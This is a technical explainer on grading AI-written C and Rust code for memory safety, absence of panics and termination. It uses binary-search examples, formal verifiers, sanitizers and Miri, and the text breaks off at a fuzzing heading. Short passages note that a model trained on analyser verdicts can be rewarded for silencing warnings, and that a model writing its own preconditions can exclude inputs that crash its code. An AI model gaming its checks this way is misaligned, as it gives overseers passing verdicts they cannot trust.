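# Grading AI-written code for memory safety, absence of panics and termination

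## What can be checked without knowing what a program is for?

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove facts about a program for every input it may receive, whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried. Engineers in avionics and railways use it on software whose failure can kill people, and the same tools can grade code that language models write. A tool's verdict on a program can count towards a benchmark score or serve as a training reward, the number a training procedure uses to make some of a model's outputs more likely and others less.

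To judge whether a program is correct, a tool needs a functional specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. Someone has to write a correct one for every task. A generic property is a requirement that applies to any program whatever its purpose, such as "no read outside an array", so it has to be stated only once. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 36,402 tasks with C programs in SV-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools, used six properties in total. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* writes each property as a short formula that stays the same from program to program. `G valid-deref` means that every pointer access is valid, `G ! overflow` that no overflow ever happens, and `F end` that the program eventually ends.

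Generic properties are attractive for grading because a model can produce far more programs than anyone could write specifications for, and a generic check runs on all of them unchanged.

### One function and its specification

Binary search looks for a value in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. It is a traditional test case for program correctness because it is short and people keep getting it wrong. Bertrand Meyer devoted a series in Communications of the ACM to it and went through five faulty attempts before he presented a sound one. Here is a correct version in C, where `a` is the array, `n` its length and `x` the value to look for:

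```c
int find(const int *a, int n, int x) {
    int lo = 0, hi = n - 1;
    while (lo <= hi) {
        int mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
        if (a[mid] < x)      lo = mid + 1;
        else if (a[mid] > x) hi = mid - 1;
        else                 return mid;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The function returns the position of `x`, or −1 if `x` is absent. Its functional specification has to say so exactly. The manual of ACSL, the annotation language of the C analysis platform Frama-C, contains a contract for a binary search (over an array of floating-point numbers), and for `find` it comes to this:

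```
assumed:   n >= 0, and a[0] to a[n-1] are valid memory
result r:  -1 <= r <= n-1
           if r >= 0, then a[r] == x
           if a is sorted and r == -1, then no a[k] equals x
```

None of the lines about the result can be reused for another task. The specification for an integer square root, another example in the manual, needs to state instead that r ≥ 0 and r² ≤ x < (r+1)².

A generic check of `find` uses only the line about valid memory and does not need the array to be sorted. On an unsorted array the function may fail to find `x`, but it still stays inside the array, never overflows and always stops. The check does need the line about valid memory, and a tool cannot derive it from the C signature, because `const int *a, int n` does not specify that `n` is the length of `a`. A person or a script therefore has to state which inputs the function may receive, so it is slightly too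 strong to say that "nobody has to write anything per task".

### Four ways to get it wrong

Each of these versions differs from the correct one by a small change, except the stub, which keeps nothing but the last line.

| Version | Change | A call that exposes it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-the-end | `hi = n` at the start | array {5}, x = 7 | reads `a[1]`, which does not exist |
| Overflowing | `mid = (lo + hi) / 2` | 2³⁰ + 1 elements, x above all of them | `lo + hi` reaches 2³¹, too large for an `int` |
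| Looping | `lo = mid` | array {5}, x = 7 | `lo` stays at 0 forever |
| Stub | the body is `return -1;` | array {5}, x = 5 | returns −1 although `a[0]` is 5 |

The past-the-end version breaks memory safety, the property that every read, write and release of memory touches only memory that is valid for it. A one-line violation is `int b[4]; b[4] = 0;`, since the four elements have the indices 0 to 3. The error in `find` comes from mixing two conventions for `hi`. Some programmers let it mark the last candidate, others the place just after it. Either convention works if the loop condition matches, but `hi = n` doesn't match `lo <= hi`. The bad read happens only when `x` is larger than every element or the array is empty. Even then, the function will usually return the right answer, −1, unless the value just past the array happens to equal `x`, so a test that compares return values would rarely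 detect the error.

SV-COMP defines memory safety a little more broadly. Beyer and Strejček list three requirements: pointer accesses must be valid, deallocations must be valid, and the program must keep track of all memory it has allocated. Losing the last pointer to a block leaks that memory but involves no invalid access, so it violates SV-COMP's definition but not the plain one.

Reading `a[n]` is also undefined behaviour, which means the language standard sets no requirements for what the program then does. So is `1 << 40` with a 32-bit `int`, which shifts by more places than the number has bits. The program may crash, continue with a stray value, or do something the programmer would never guess from the source. Under the rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, only the first memory violation on an execution path counts, because the behaviour after it is undefined.

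An integer overflow occurs when an arithmetic result does not fit its type. A 32-bit `int` holds at most 2³¹ − 1, so `INT_MAX + 1` overflows, and in C signed overflow is itself undefined behaviour. The overflow in `find` is the most famous bug of this kind. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the faulty line, `(low + high) / 2`, had been in the Java library for about nine years, in code he wrote himself, and in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* for two decades. Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. The sum overflows only for arrays of about 2³⁰ elements or more. Such an array of 4-byte integers takes up four gigabytes, which no ordinary test suite allocates. Bloch's first fix for C also relied on signed overflow, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves this undefined.

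Bentley's proof of binary search missed the overflow because he reasoned about whole numbers, which have no largest element. He had conceded the gap in *Communications of the ACM* in 1983, when he asked how one would prove the program free of run-time errors such as "word overflow". Debian's *binary_search.c* has the same gap. The file has a full functional contract, computes `(l + u) / 2`, and states as an axiom that half the sum of two ordered integers lies between them. The axiom is true in mathematics but false for 32-bit arithmetic when the sum wraps around. Generic checks therefore complement functional proofs by covering faults that proofs over ideal numbers leave out.

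Other languages respond to the same mistakes differently. In Java, the sum `low + high` silently wraps around to a negative number when it overflows, and the program throws an exception only when it uses the negative midpoint as an array index (Bloch). Ada requires run-time checks for errors such as out-of-bounds indexing, and a failed check raises an exception instead of leaving the behaviour undefined (AdaCore and Thales, *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK*, 2020). In Rust, a failed run-time check causes a panic, which is a controlled stop of the program. For example, `let first = v[0];` panics if the list `v` is empty. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a model checker for Rust, lists arithmetic overflow, division by zero, out-of-bounds indexing and calling `unwrap()` on an empty optional value among the causes of panics. It distinguishes panics from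 undefined behaviour, and both from functional correctness. Crash-freedom means the absence of memory errors, panics and other run-time errors.

Crash-freedom does not include termination, the property that the program finishes on every permitted input. If `i` starts inside the array, `while (i < n) a[i] = 0;` writes only within the array but never ends, because nothing increases `i`. The looping version of `find` has the same problem, though it is harder to see. When one or two candidates remain, `mid` equals `lo`, so `lo = mid` changes nothing. Meyer explains why the `+ 1` is needed when he goes through the proof in Communications of the ACM. The midpoint must be allowed to equal the lower bound, or the search could not examine a single remaining element, so the next lower bound has to be past the midpoint.

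A stub containing only `return -1;` passes every generic check, because it touches no memory, does no arithmetic and stops at once, but it is useless. It even satisfies most of the functional contract, since −1 lies in the permitted range and the line about r ≥ 0 never applies. It fails only the last line, which requires that no element equals `x` when the result is −1.

### What a single run can refute

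Crash-freedom and termination differ in a way that matters when grading code by running or analysing it. Alpern and Schneider gave the standard account in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They model an execution as an infinite sequence of program states and a property as the set of acceptable sequences. If the program stops, its final state repeats forever.

A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is a point i such that no continuation β of the first i states σᵢ gets back into P:

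σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

A single finite run is enough to refute crash-freedom, because nothing a program does after the out-of-bounds read of `a[n]` can undo it. The run can also serve as evidence, since anyone can repeat it with the array {5} and x = 7 and observe the bad access. But even a million clean runs do not prove that a program is crash-free.

A liveness property demands some "good thing" eventually. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation that lies in P:

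∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

Termination is a standard example of a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, in this case that the program reaches its final instruction. However long a program has been running, it might still stop at the next step, so waiting cannot prove that it will never terminate.

If a debugger shows that `lo`, `hi` and everything else in the looping version have the same values at the start of two successive rounds, the loop is endless, because the same state leads to the same next step. That conclusion depends on the program text as well as the observed run. The method also misses many endless programs that never repeat a state, such as one with a counter that could grow without limit. A grader can instead require an answer within ten seconds. This is a safety property, because once a run has passed ten seconds without an answer, nothing it does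 later can meet the requirement. It differs from termination, since a correct program that takes longer than ten seconds fails it.

Alpern and Schneider note that safety proofs use an invariant, a fact that stays true at every step, while liveness proofs use a quantity that cannot decrease forever. For the correct `find`, the invariant is 0 ≤ lo and hi ≤ n − 1. While the loop runs, `mid` lies between `lo` and `hi`, so `a[mid]` exists. The decreasing quantity is hi − lo. Every round that does not return lowers it by at least one, and the loop stops when it falls below zero. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, total correctness combines termination with partial correctness, the claim that if the program stops, its answer is right.

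### What a tool may answer

A sound analyser never misses a violation of the properties it covers, provided its stated assumptions hold. An unsound tool can produce a missed fault by passing a program that some permitted input would break. For example, a harness that tries arrays of up to a thousand elements misses the fault in the overflowing version. The opposite error is a false alarm, a reported fault that no permitted execution can produce. An analyser that does not keep track of how `mid` relates to `lo` and `hi` may warn about `a[mid]` in the correct version. A tool that flags every line is sound, so the difficulty is in being sound while still passing correct programs.

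Whether an alarm is false can depend on who calls the function. A warning about `a[mid]` is false under the assumption that `n` is the length of `a`, but justified without it, because some caller could pass a wrong length.

AdaCore and Thales divide static analysers, which examine code without running it, into bug finders and verifiers. Bug finders look for violations and need little preparation, but may produce many false alarms. Verifiers guarantee that violations are absent and give fewer false alarms, but need some preparation. A grade for AI-written code may come from either, but a report of no faults means much less from a bug finder.

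A run may also end without an answer. Lecture slides on SV-COMP from UNSW (2026) list the outcomes as true, false and unknown, with unknown used when the tool cannot decide, crashes, or runs out of time or memory. Each of these unknown outcomes is an inconclusive verdict, as is a failure to parse the program. Delmas and colleagues add that a verdict can be inconclusive because the loop limit is too low for the tool to cover every execution. An inconclusive verdict is not evidence of a fault, since a correct program can also receive one.

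### A ladder from tidy code to full correctness

Industry has had a scale for these distinctions for some years. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, and the tool GNATprove can automatically prove properties of programs written in it. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from AdaCore, which distributes GNATprove, defines five levels of assurance, each including the ones below it.

At Stone level, the code follows the rules of the SPARK subset but may still be wrong in many ways. Bronze adds correct initialisation and data flow, so the program never reads a variable before it is set. Silver adds the absence of run-time errors. Gold adds proof of key integrity properties, such as an invariant that critical data must always satisfy, and Platinum is full functional proof of the requirements.

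In these terms, grading by generic properties aims roughly at Silver. Silver rules out division by zero, buffer overflow, integer overflow and unexpected exceptions. It doesn't cover `Storage_Error`, which Ada raises when memory runs out, so a Silver program can still crash for that reason. Silver also goes beyond crash-freedom by guaranteeing that functions contain no infinite loop or recursion. Bronze already guarantees this for simple code, but when proving that a loop ends requires an explicit decreasing quantity, the guarantee comes only with the proofs at Silver.

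AdaCore recommends Silver as the default target for critical software, largely because it takes relatively little work. It needs some contracts (requirements on a function's inputs and guarantees about its result), but far fewer than a functional proof does. Typically 95% to 98% of the run-time checks are proved automatically, and engineers prove the rest manually or justify them in writing. These are the vendor's own figures for code in a language designed to make proof easy, so they can't be used to predict results for C written by a language model. Teams rarely attempt Platinum, and usually only for small parts of an application.

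GNATprove runs with the same switches for Silver and Gold. The levels differ in what people have written down for the tool to prove. A SPARK translation of the stub would easily reach Silver. It would also reach Gold if the only integrity property were that the result lies between −1 and n − 1. It would fall short of Gold only if a contract specified what −1 means.

AdaCore also warns programmers against "pleasing the tools", which means changing code only to get fewer messages from the analyser. It advises them to leave the code alone and justify the message instead. A model trained on the analyser's verdict is rewarded for making the messages go away, so it can't do this unless the grader also accepts justifications.

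## How do formal tools look for crashes?

GNATprove's messages are mostly about run-time checks, and other tools that look for crashes also start from these checks. The tool inserts an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever execution reaches it, before every operation that could go wrong. The operation alone determines the assertion, so nobody has to write it. For example, a division needs a non-zero divisor, and a read through a pointer needs valid memory. Proving a program crash-free then means proving that none of these assertions can fail.

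In the correct binary search they look roughly like this, where `fits(e)` means that the exact value of `e` lies between −2³¹ and 2³¹ − 1, and `readable(p)` means that `p` points to valid memory.

```c
int find(const int *a, int n, int x) {
    assert(fits(n - 1));
    int lo = 0, hi = n - 1;
    while (lo <= hi) {
        assert(fits(hi - lo));
        assert(fits(lo + (hi - lo) / 2));
        int mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
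        assert(readable(a + mid));
        if (a[mid] < x) {
            assert(fits(mid + 1));
            lo = mid + 1;
        } else if (a[mid] > x) {
            assert(fits(mid - 1));
            hi = mid - 1;
        } else return mid;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The past-the-end version of `find` violates the `readable` assertion, and the overflowing version violates `fits(lo + hi)`. The looping version and the stub violate neither assertion because they perform no invalid operations.

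A tool needs a model of memory to decide `readable(a + mid)`. The *Memory Model and Pointer Safety* page for ESBMC, a model checker for C and several other languages, describes a common one. It represents a pointer as the object it points into and a byte offset within that object. Adding `mid` to `a` changes the offset but not the object, so the read is in bounds if the offset lies within the object's size. ESBMC also tracks whether each heap object is still allocated, so a read after `free` fails even at a valid offset.

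From here the tools differ in how they try to prove the assertions.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking translates all executions up to a loop limit into one formula and searches for an execution that breaks an assertion. CBMC does this for C, and Kani translates Rust programs into CBMC's input format. The tool needs a starting point, usually a proof harness, which is a small driver that calls the function with arbitrary inputs. For example, a harness could call the past-the-end version, with `hi = n` at the start, on a one-element array, where the element and `x` can have any value.

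The tool first removes the program's loop by unrolling it into a fixed number of copies of the body, each inside an `if` with the loop condition. After the last copy it adds an unwinding assertion, which fails if some execution would need another iteration.

Next, it gives every assignment a fresh variable. This is called static single assignment form, and it turns instructions that happen in order into equations that hold all at once. Two copies of the body give these equations (leaving out the overflow checks):

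```
lo1  = 0
hi1  = 1
g1   = (lo1 <= hi1)                       round 1 happens
mid1 = lo1 + (hi1 - lo1) / 2
lo2  = (a[mid1] < x) ? mid1 + 1 : lo1
hi2  = (a[mid1] > x) ? mid1 - 1 : hi1
g2   = g1 && a[mid1] != x && lo2 <= hi2   round 2 happens
mid2 = lo2 + (hi2 - lo2) / 2
```

The tool then joins the equations with the claim that some assertion fails. Delmas and colleagues write the formula as

ψₖ = SSA(Pₖ) ∧ ⋁ ¬φₚ, with p ranging over Asserts(Pₖ)

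Pₖ is the program with its loops unrolled k times, SSA(Pₖ) is the set of equations, and φₚ is the condition that assertion p requires. Asserts(Pₖ) contains the inserted checks, the unwinding assertions and any assertions the programmer wrote. In the example, the check on the second read is "if g2 is true, then 0 ≤ mid2 < 1". Its negation is "g2 is true and mid2 lies outside that range".

A solver then looks for values that make ψₖ true. A SAT solver works only with true/false variables, so each `int` becomes 32 of them and addition becomes a circuit. An SMT solver accepts arithmetic and arrays more directly. Both use numbers with as many bits as on the real machine, so they account for overflow, which Bentley's proof missed because it assumed whole numbers of unlimited size.

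Here the solver could return a[0] = 5 and x = 7. Then lo2 and hi2 are both 1, the second round happens, and mid2 is 1, one place past the end. A developer can check this counterexample by running the program on those values. Kani can also write it out as an ordinary Rust test. In the correct version, hi1 is 0 instead of 1, which makes g2 false whatever a[0] and x are. The formula has no solution, so every check holds for one-element arrays. Longer arrays need a different harness and more copies of the loop.

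This works well even on code that already has tests. In Hifitime, a Rust library for time calculations, Delmas and colleagues report that 11 harnesses checking only for panics found eight categories of bugs that 78 existing tests had missed. The library's author wrote the harnesses with little experience of formal verification. Hifitime is a favourable case, though, since its maintainers chose to adopt Kani.

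The formulas can also become too large to solve. Kani normally copies called functions into the harness, so it has to unroll a shared function's loop again for every caller. When Hifitime's maintainers added automatically generated harnesses, 57 of 158 exceeded a 60-second limit for this reason.

A grader with a tight time limit could get different verdicts on the same code from two tools that use the same method. In *A Tale of Two Case Studies* (2025), Tafese, Gurfinkel and colleagues compared Kani with their own model checker, SeaBMC, on 83 harnesses for Rust data structures. SeaBMC was usually about ten times faster. With a 30-minute limit, it timed out once and Kani timed out five times. They caution that the two tools are hard to compare fairly. Part of the difference may come from compiler optimisations that settle some checks before SeaBMC calls a solver.

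### What the model checkers check by default

A verdict covers only the checks that were switched on. Delmas and colleagues list the following for Kani:

| Check | Inserted by | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Signed overflow | Kani | default |
| Unsigned overflow | CBMC | default |
| Division by zero | Kani | default |
| Shift by an invalid number of places | Kani | default |
| Null or dangling pointer | CBMC | default |
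| Misaligned pointer converted to a reference | Kani | default |
| Array index out of bounds | both | default |
| Panics, including a failed `unwrap()` | Kani | default |
| Reaching code marked unreachable | Kani | default |
| Infinite or NaN value converted to an integer | Kani | default |
| Remainder in a division that should be exact | Kani | default |
| Value invalid for its type, such as a `bool` of 3 | Kani | opt-in |
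| Read of uninitialised memory | Kani | opt-in |

NaN ("not a number") is the floating-point result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. The last two checks are opt-in because they slow the solver down. Kani's *Soundness* page also lists memory leaks as a default check, but the paper's table does not include them.

Since version 6.0, CBMC has by default checked pointers, array bounds, division by zero, shifts and signed overflow, and added unwinding assertions, according to Ubuntu Manpages' *cbmc* page. A script that runs an older CBMC with no flags gets none of these "standard checks", so its successes are weak evidence that the code is safe. Version 6 still needs flags to check for unsigned overflow, memory leaks and NaN. Unsigned arithmetic in C wraps around by definition, but Kani reports it as an overflow in Rust, so the same algorithm can pass in C and fail in Rust.

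ESBMC's own pages are inconsistent about which checks run by default. ESBMC's *Documentation* includes integer overflow and memory leaks among the defaults. The README in ESBMC's code repository lists only pointer safety, array bounds, division by zero and the programmer's assertions, and according to an older page of ESBMC instructions, overflow and leak checks are off unless requested. The memory-model page also describes leak detection as opt-in. It is safest for a grader to pass `--overflow-check` and `--memory-leak-check` explicitly and record the ESBMC version.

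CBMC and ESBMC also assume by default that `malloc`, the C function that allocates memory, may fail and return a null pointer. Code that uses the result without testing it for null then fails the pointer check. The missing test is a real fault in a server, but a grader of short exercises may prefer to turn the assumption off, which ESBMC allows with `--force-malloc-success`.

### Abstract interpretation

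Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with descriptions that cover every possible value, such as a range for each variable, and carries these descriptions through the program. According to Debian's *goto-analyzer* manual, CBMC under-approximates a program's behaviour by leaving out executions that are too long, whereas an abstract interpreter over-approximates it by including executions that can't happen.

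Eva, an analyser in Frama-C, computes the values a divisor might take and warns about the division if they include zero, according to its manual for Frama-C 33.0, *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026). If Eva gives no warning, the divisor can't be zero in any real execution. The same reasoning applies to array indices.

Suppose `find` receives an array of exactly 100 elements. Working with plain ranges by hand gives these values inside the loop:

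| | `lo` | `hi` | computed `mid` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 99 | 49 |
| Round 2 | 0 to 50 | 48 to 99 | −1 to 99 |
| Round 3 and after | 0 to 99 | 0 to 99 | −49 to 148 |

After the first round, either `lo` has become 50 or `hi` has become 48. The analysis merges the two outcomes one variable at a time, so the ranges now include the pair lo = 50, hi = 48, which the loop condition rules out. With these ranges, `hi - lo` lies between −2 and 99, half of it between −1 and 49, and `mid` between −1 and 99. Since −1 is not a valid index, the analysis raises an alarm about `a[mid]`. The alarm is false, because `mid` always lies between `lo` and `hi`. In the third round, the upper end of the range for `mid` also becomes an invalid index.

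Eva's optional "octagon" domain tracks sums and differences of two variables, so it can record that hi − lo ≥ 0. This would raise the lower bound of `mid` to 0, but the upper bound would stay at 99 + 49 = 148, because `mid <= hi` depends on a relation among three quantities.

Another remedy is to avoid merging states. Eva's option `-eva-slevel` sets how many states the analysis may keep separate at each point. In an array of 100 elements, each index is the midpoint for only one pair of `lo` and `hi`, so a limit of a few hundred should let Eva follow every case exactly and remove the alarm. This approach would not work for an array of unknown length.

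Eva may extend a variable's range in one jump instead of following a loop iteration by iteration. This step, called widening, deliberately gives up some precision to guarantee that the analysis finishes. In an example from the manual, a variable ends up as an even number between 0 and 200, and Eva reports an even number between 0 and 256. That range is correct but wider than necessary, and it leads to a false alarm if the variable indexes an array of 201 elements.

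Counting alarms is a poor way to score a program. After raising an alarm, Eva generally continues as if the operation had succeeded, so its later results hold only if that alarm was false. For example, the ranges in the third row above assume that the read in round 2 used a valid index. If a divisor can only be zero, the analysis stops following that path, and faults further along it produce no alarms. A program with one certain crash near the start can therefore get fewer alarms than a correct program with several loops that are hard to analyze.

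### Deductive verification

Deductive verification replaces the rounds of a loop with a logical argument about one arbitrary round. Write {P} S {Q} for "if P holds and S finishes normally, then Q holds afterwards". Leaving out a condition on which memory the loop may change, the rule in Delmas and colleagues is:

if {I ∧ G} B {I}, then {I} while (G) B {I ∧ ¬G}

Suppose a loop has condition G, body B and invariant I. If I is true before the loop starts, and running B when G and I are true always leaves I true, then I is still true when the loop stops, however many times B ran. A person or another program has to supply I.

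For `find`, the annotations in Frama-C's language ACSL would be:

```c
/*@ requires n >= 0 && \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing; */
int find(const int *a, int n, int x) {
    int lo = 0, hi = n - 1;
    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= lo && hi <= n - 1;
        loop assigns lo, hi; */
    while (lo <= hi) { ... }
```

The safety proof sketched earlier showed that this invariant keeps `a[mid]` inside the array. The invariant also rules out overflow. Together with the loop condition, it gives 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n − 1, so `hi - lo` fits in an `int`, and the largest possible `mid + 1` is n, which also fits. The invariant holds on entry, when `lo` is 0 and `hi` is n − 1. Each round can only raise `lo` or lower `hi`, so the invariant still holds at the end of the round. This argument covers arrays of every length, including those too long for any model checker to unroll the loop.

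Without the invariant, the proof fails even though the code is correct, because the tool must allow for any `lo` and `hi` that satisfy the loop condition. These include `lo = hi = -7`, and `a[-7]` is not valid memory. An assertion may therefore go unproved only because an annotation is missing. Proving that the search also returns the right answer requires a sorted array and a stronger invariant, namely that everything before `lo` is smaller than `x` and everything after `hi` is larger.

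In Frama-C, the RTE plug-in inserts the run-time assertions and the WP plug-in tries to prove them. WP, short for "weakest precondition", works backwards from what must hold after a statement to what must hold before it. For `0 <= lo` to hold after `lo = mid + 1`, `0 <= mid + 1` must hold before it. WP doesn't call RTE unless the user adds the option `-wp-rte`. Without that option, WP can prove every annotation in a file and still not show that the code is free of overflow or bad reads.

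Prusti, a deductive verifier for safe Rust, tries to prove by default that a program cannot panic. Binary search needs shorter annotations in Rust. A slice, Rust's view of a run of array elements, includes its length, so nobody has to state that `n` is the length of `a`. If `lo` and `hi` are unsigned and `hi` is the index just after the last candidate, the invariant only needs to be `hi <= a.len()`.

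Kani also accepts loop invariants, so a user can begin with unrolling and add an invariant where unrolling is too slow. Delmas and colleagues report that checking one loop in Hifitime took 91.8 seconds with 19 rounds of unrolling and 0.2 seconds with an invariant. With an invariant, Kani analyses the loop body only twice, however many times the loop would run.

For AI-written code, the model could supply the invariants itself. This is fairly safe, because the tool has to prove an invariant before relying on it, and a false one makes the proof fail. Delmas and colleagues had an AI coding assistant write contracts for Hifitime and say that such specifications "do not need to be trusted". As evidence they cite three bad contracts that Kani caught, but Kani timed out on two of them and the third didn't compile, so none shows Kani rejecting a false claim. The statement is also too strong for `requires`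 lines, because the tool assumes they hold when it checks the function, so a model that writes its own can exclude inputs that crash its code.

### What the tools leave out

Kani's most important gap is that it doesn't model Rust's aliasing rules, so it detects a violation only if the violation leads to some other failure, such as a bad read. Under these rules, while a program holds a mutable reference to some memory, nothing else may access that memory, and the compiler may optimise on that basis. The compiler enforces this in ordinary code, but raw pointers can break it inside `unsafe` blocks, where the programmer is responsible for some of the rules. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* lists data races, misuse of inline assembly and some errors in how pointers are derived as other undefined behaviour that Kani does not detect.

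These gaps can affect the checks that passed. Kani's *Undefined Behaviour* page explains that a program with undefined behaviour has, in principle, no defined meaning anywhere, including in the parts Kani analysed. This hardly matters for safe Rust, because the compiler already rules out such cases. A grader that accepts `unsafe` code should run a second tool that checks aliasing.

C compilers may assume that pointers to incompatible types never refer to the same memory, but Eva does not check that a program's pointer casts respect this aliasing rule. Bühler and colleagues note that critical embedded code has mostly avoided the resulting bugs because its developers turn off most optimisations. Code from a language model will more often be compiled with the usual optimisations.

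| Tool | Default checks | What a person supplies | What "yes" means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kani | panics, overflow, invalid pointers | harness; loop bounds or invariants | no check fails on the harness's inputs, provided the unwinding assertions pass | aliasing rules, data races |
| CBMC 6 | pointers, array bounds, signed overflow, division, shifts | harness and loop bounds | as for Kani | unsigned overflow, leaks and NaN, unless requested |
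| ESBMC | pointers, array bounds, division; its pages conflict on overflow and leaks | harness and loop bounds | as for Kani | deadlocks and data races, unless requested |
| Eva (Frama-C 33.0) | invalid or uninitialised memory, signed overflow, division, shifts, NaN | starting function and its inputs; precision settings | no covered error in any execution from that start | C aliasing rules, termination |
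| WP with RTE | the assertions that RTE inserts | preconditions and loop invariants | every assertion holds for all inputs that meet the preconditions | errors for which RTE inserts no assertion |
| Prusti | panics | preconditions and loop invariants | no panic on any input that meets the preconditions | `unsafe` code |

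## How do sanitizers, Miri and fuzzing differ from formal checks?

Kani, Eva and the other formal tools analyze a program without running it. A grader can also run the program and check each operation as it happens. This approach needs no loop bounds or invariants, but the verdict covers only the inputs the grader tried.

### AddressSanitizer

A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler inserts into a program to report memory errors or undefined behaviour while it runs. AddressSanitizer detects memory errors in C and C++. These languages keep no record of which addresses are valid, so a read just past an array usually returns whatever is stored there. AddressSanitizer keeps this record in a separate region called shadow memory.

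Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012), in *AddressSanitizer*, describe how it works. Each shadow byte covers eight bytes of the program's memory. A value of 0 means that the program may use all eight, a value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many from the start, and a negative value means that it may use none. Before each read or write of up to four bytes, the compiler inserts a test like this:

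```
s = shadow byte at (address >> 3) + offset
if s != 0 and (address & 7) + size > s: report and stop
```

Here `address >> 3` is the address divided by eight, and `address & 7` is the position within the group of eight bytes.

Suppose a test calls the past-the-end version of `find` with the array {5} on the heap and x = 7. The array occupies four bytes, so its shadow byte is 4. The read of `a[0]` passes the check because 0 + 4 is not greater than 4. The program then stops with a report when it tries to read `a[1]`, since 4 + 4 exceeds 4. Without the sanitizer, the test would most likely have passed.

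AddressSanitizer also places unusable gaps, called redzones, around every object, so that a small overrun lands in memory marked invalid. When the program frees a block, the tool marks it invalid and temporarily holds it in a quarantine to delay its reuse. Accessing the block through an old pointer during that time triggers a report.

This design misses some errors. An access far beyond an array can jump over the redzone into another valid object. A program that allocates and frees enough memory empties the quarantine, which holds 256 MB by default, and a stale pointer may then refer to a new object. The compiler inserts the checks after it has optimised the code, so accesses that the optimiser removes go unchecked. For example, the violation in `int b[4]; b[4] = 0;` may disappear because nothing reads `b`.

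Serebryany and colleagues measured AddressSanitizer's average slowdown at 73% on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of benchmark programs, with memory use 3.37 times as high. They had set the quarantine for freed memory to zero and turned off the recording of call stacks, so the overhead in normal use is higher. LLVM's current *AddressSanitizer* documentation gives the typical slowdown as twofold. In *RangeSanitizer*, Gorter and Giuffrida (2025) attribute much of the overhead to checking addresses one at a time instead of whole ranges.

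In ten months of regular testing, AddressSanitizer found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser, 210 of them uses of freed memory. Serebryany and colleagues name fuzzing and Chromium's existing unit tests as the two main sources of these reports.

### UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, or UBSan, inserts checks for signed overflow, invalid shifts, division by zero, null or misaligned pointers and some conversions between number types. It would report `lo + hi` in the overflowing version of `find` if a test used a large enough array. Its array-bounds check works only where the compiler can determine the array's length, so it doesn't cover `a[mid]`, where `a` is only a pointer. A grader of C code therefore also needs AddressSanitizer.

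Two settings described in LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* can change a grade: whether a failed check stops the program, and which checks are on. By default, the program prints a message and continues after most failed checks, so a grader that looks only at the exit status could pass a program that overflowed, unless the grader compiles with `-fno-sanitize-recover`. The group `-fsanitize=integer` includes checks for unsigned overflow and conversions that lose data, which are often unintended but are not undefined behaviour. With these checks on, a correct hash function that relies on unsigned wraparound would produce reports.

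UBSan can slow programs more than AddressSanitizer does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who built a tool that removes redundant checks, measured slowdowns of 160.1% for UBSan and 73.8% for AddressSanitizer on SPEC programs. UBSan's slowdown comes from the combined overhead of many checks. *Bunshin* (2017) reports that none of its 19 checks adds more than 40% alone, but that all of them together add over 228%.

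Other sanitizers detect the use of uninitialised memory (MemorySanitizer) and data races (ThreadSanitizer). A grader can't switch them all on at once, so checking for more kinds of error requires compiling and running the program several times.

### Miri

Miri is an interpreter for Rust programs. It executes the compiler's intermediate code, MIR, one statement at a time, so it can track facts that a compiled program doesn't keep. It records whether each byte of memory has been initialised and which allocation each pointer came from (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, *Miri*, 2026).

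One of their examples creates an 8-bit integer from uninitialised memory, then asserts that the integer is less than, equal to or greater than zero. When they compiled the program with optimisations, the assertion failed. Rust treats uninitialised memory as a separate state rather than an unknown number, so the compiler doesn't have to give the integer one consistent value. Miri reports the line that creates the integer, which is where the error is.

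Miri also checks the aliasing rules that Kani leaves out, so Delmas and colleagues recommend using both tools on `unsafe` code. Rust has not yet settled these rules. Miri supports two proposals for them, Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows, and *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found Tree Borrows significantly more permissive. The same program can therefore pass or fail depending on which proposal the grader selects.

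Jung and colleagues claim that Miri can find all undefined behaviour, as Rust's developers currently understand it, in deterministic programs. The claim applies to the execution that Miri runs. In a program with several threads, the result can depend on their timing, which Miri sets using a random seed. A simple data race in their paper showed up in about 90% of executions, and a real bug in the standard library in about 5%.

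All this tracking makes Miri slow. On a small array program, Jung and colleagues found it about 3,000 to 7,000 times slower than unoptimised compiled code. They put the slowdown at less than 10 times for sanitizers and 20 to 50 times for Valgrind, which monitors an ordinary compiled program. Miri is too slow for typical fuzzing but usable on short tests.

Researchers ran Miri on the tests of the 100,778 Rust libraries with the most recent downloads to see how much existing code it can handle. Of 1,569,485 tests, 70.3% passed, 22.5% failed and 7.2% ran out of time. A failure often doesn't mean the code is faulty. Among the 59,136 libraries that had tests and could be built, 7.8% showed undefined behaviour, but 21.7% used an operation Miri doesn't support, such as a call into a C library. A grader should record an unsupported operation as inconclusive.

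Rust libraries that call C or C++ code can still contain faults. One study combined Miri with an interpreter for the compiled C and C++ code, and found 46 instances of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 libraries.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

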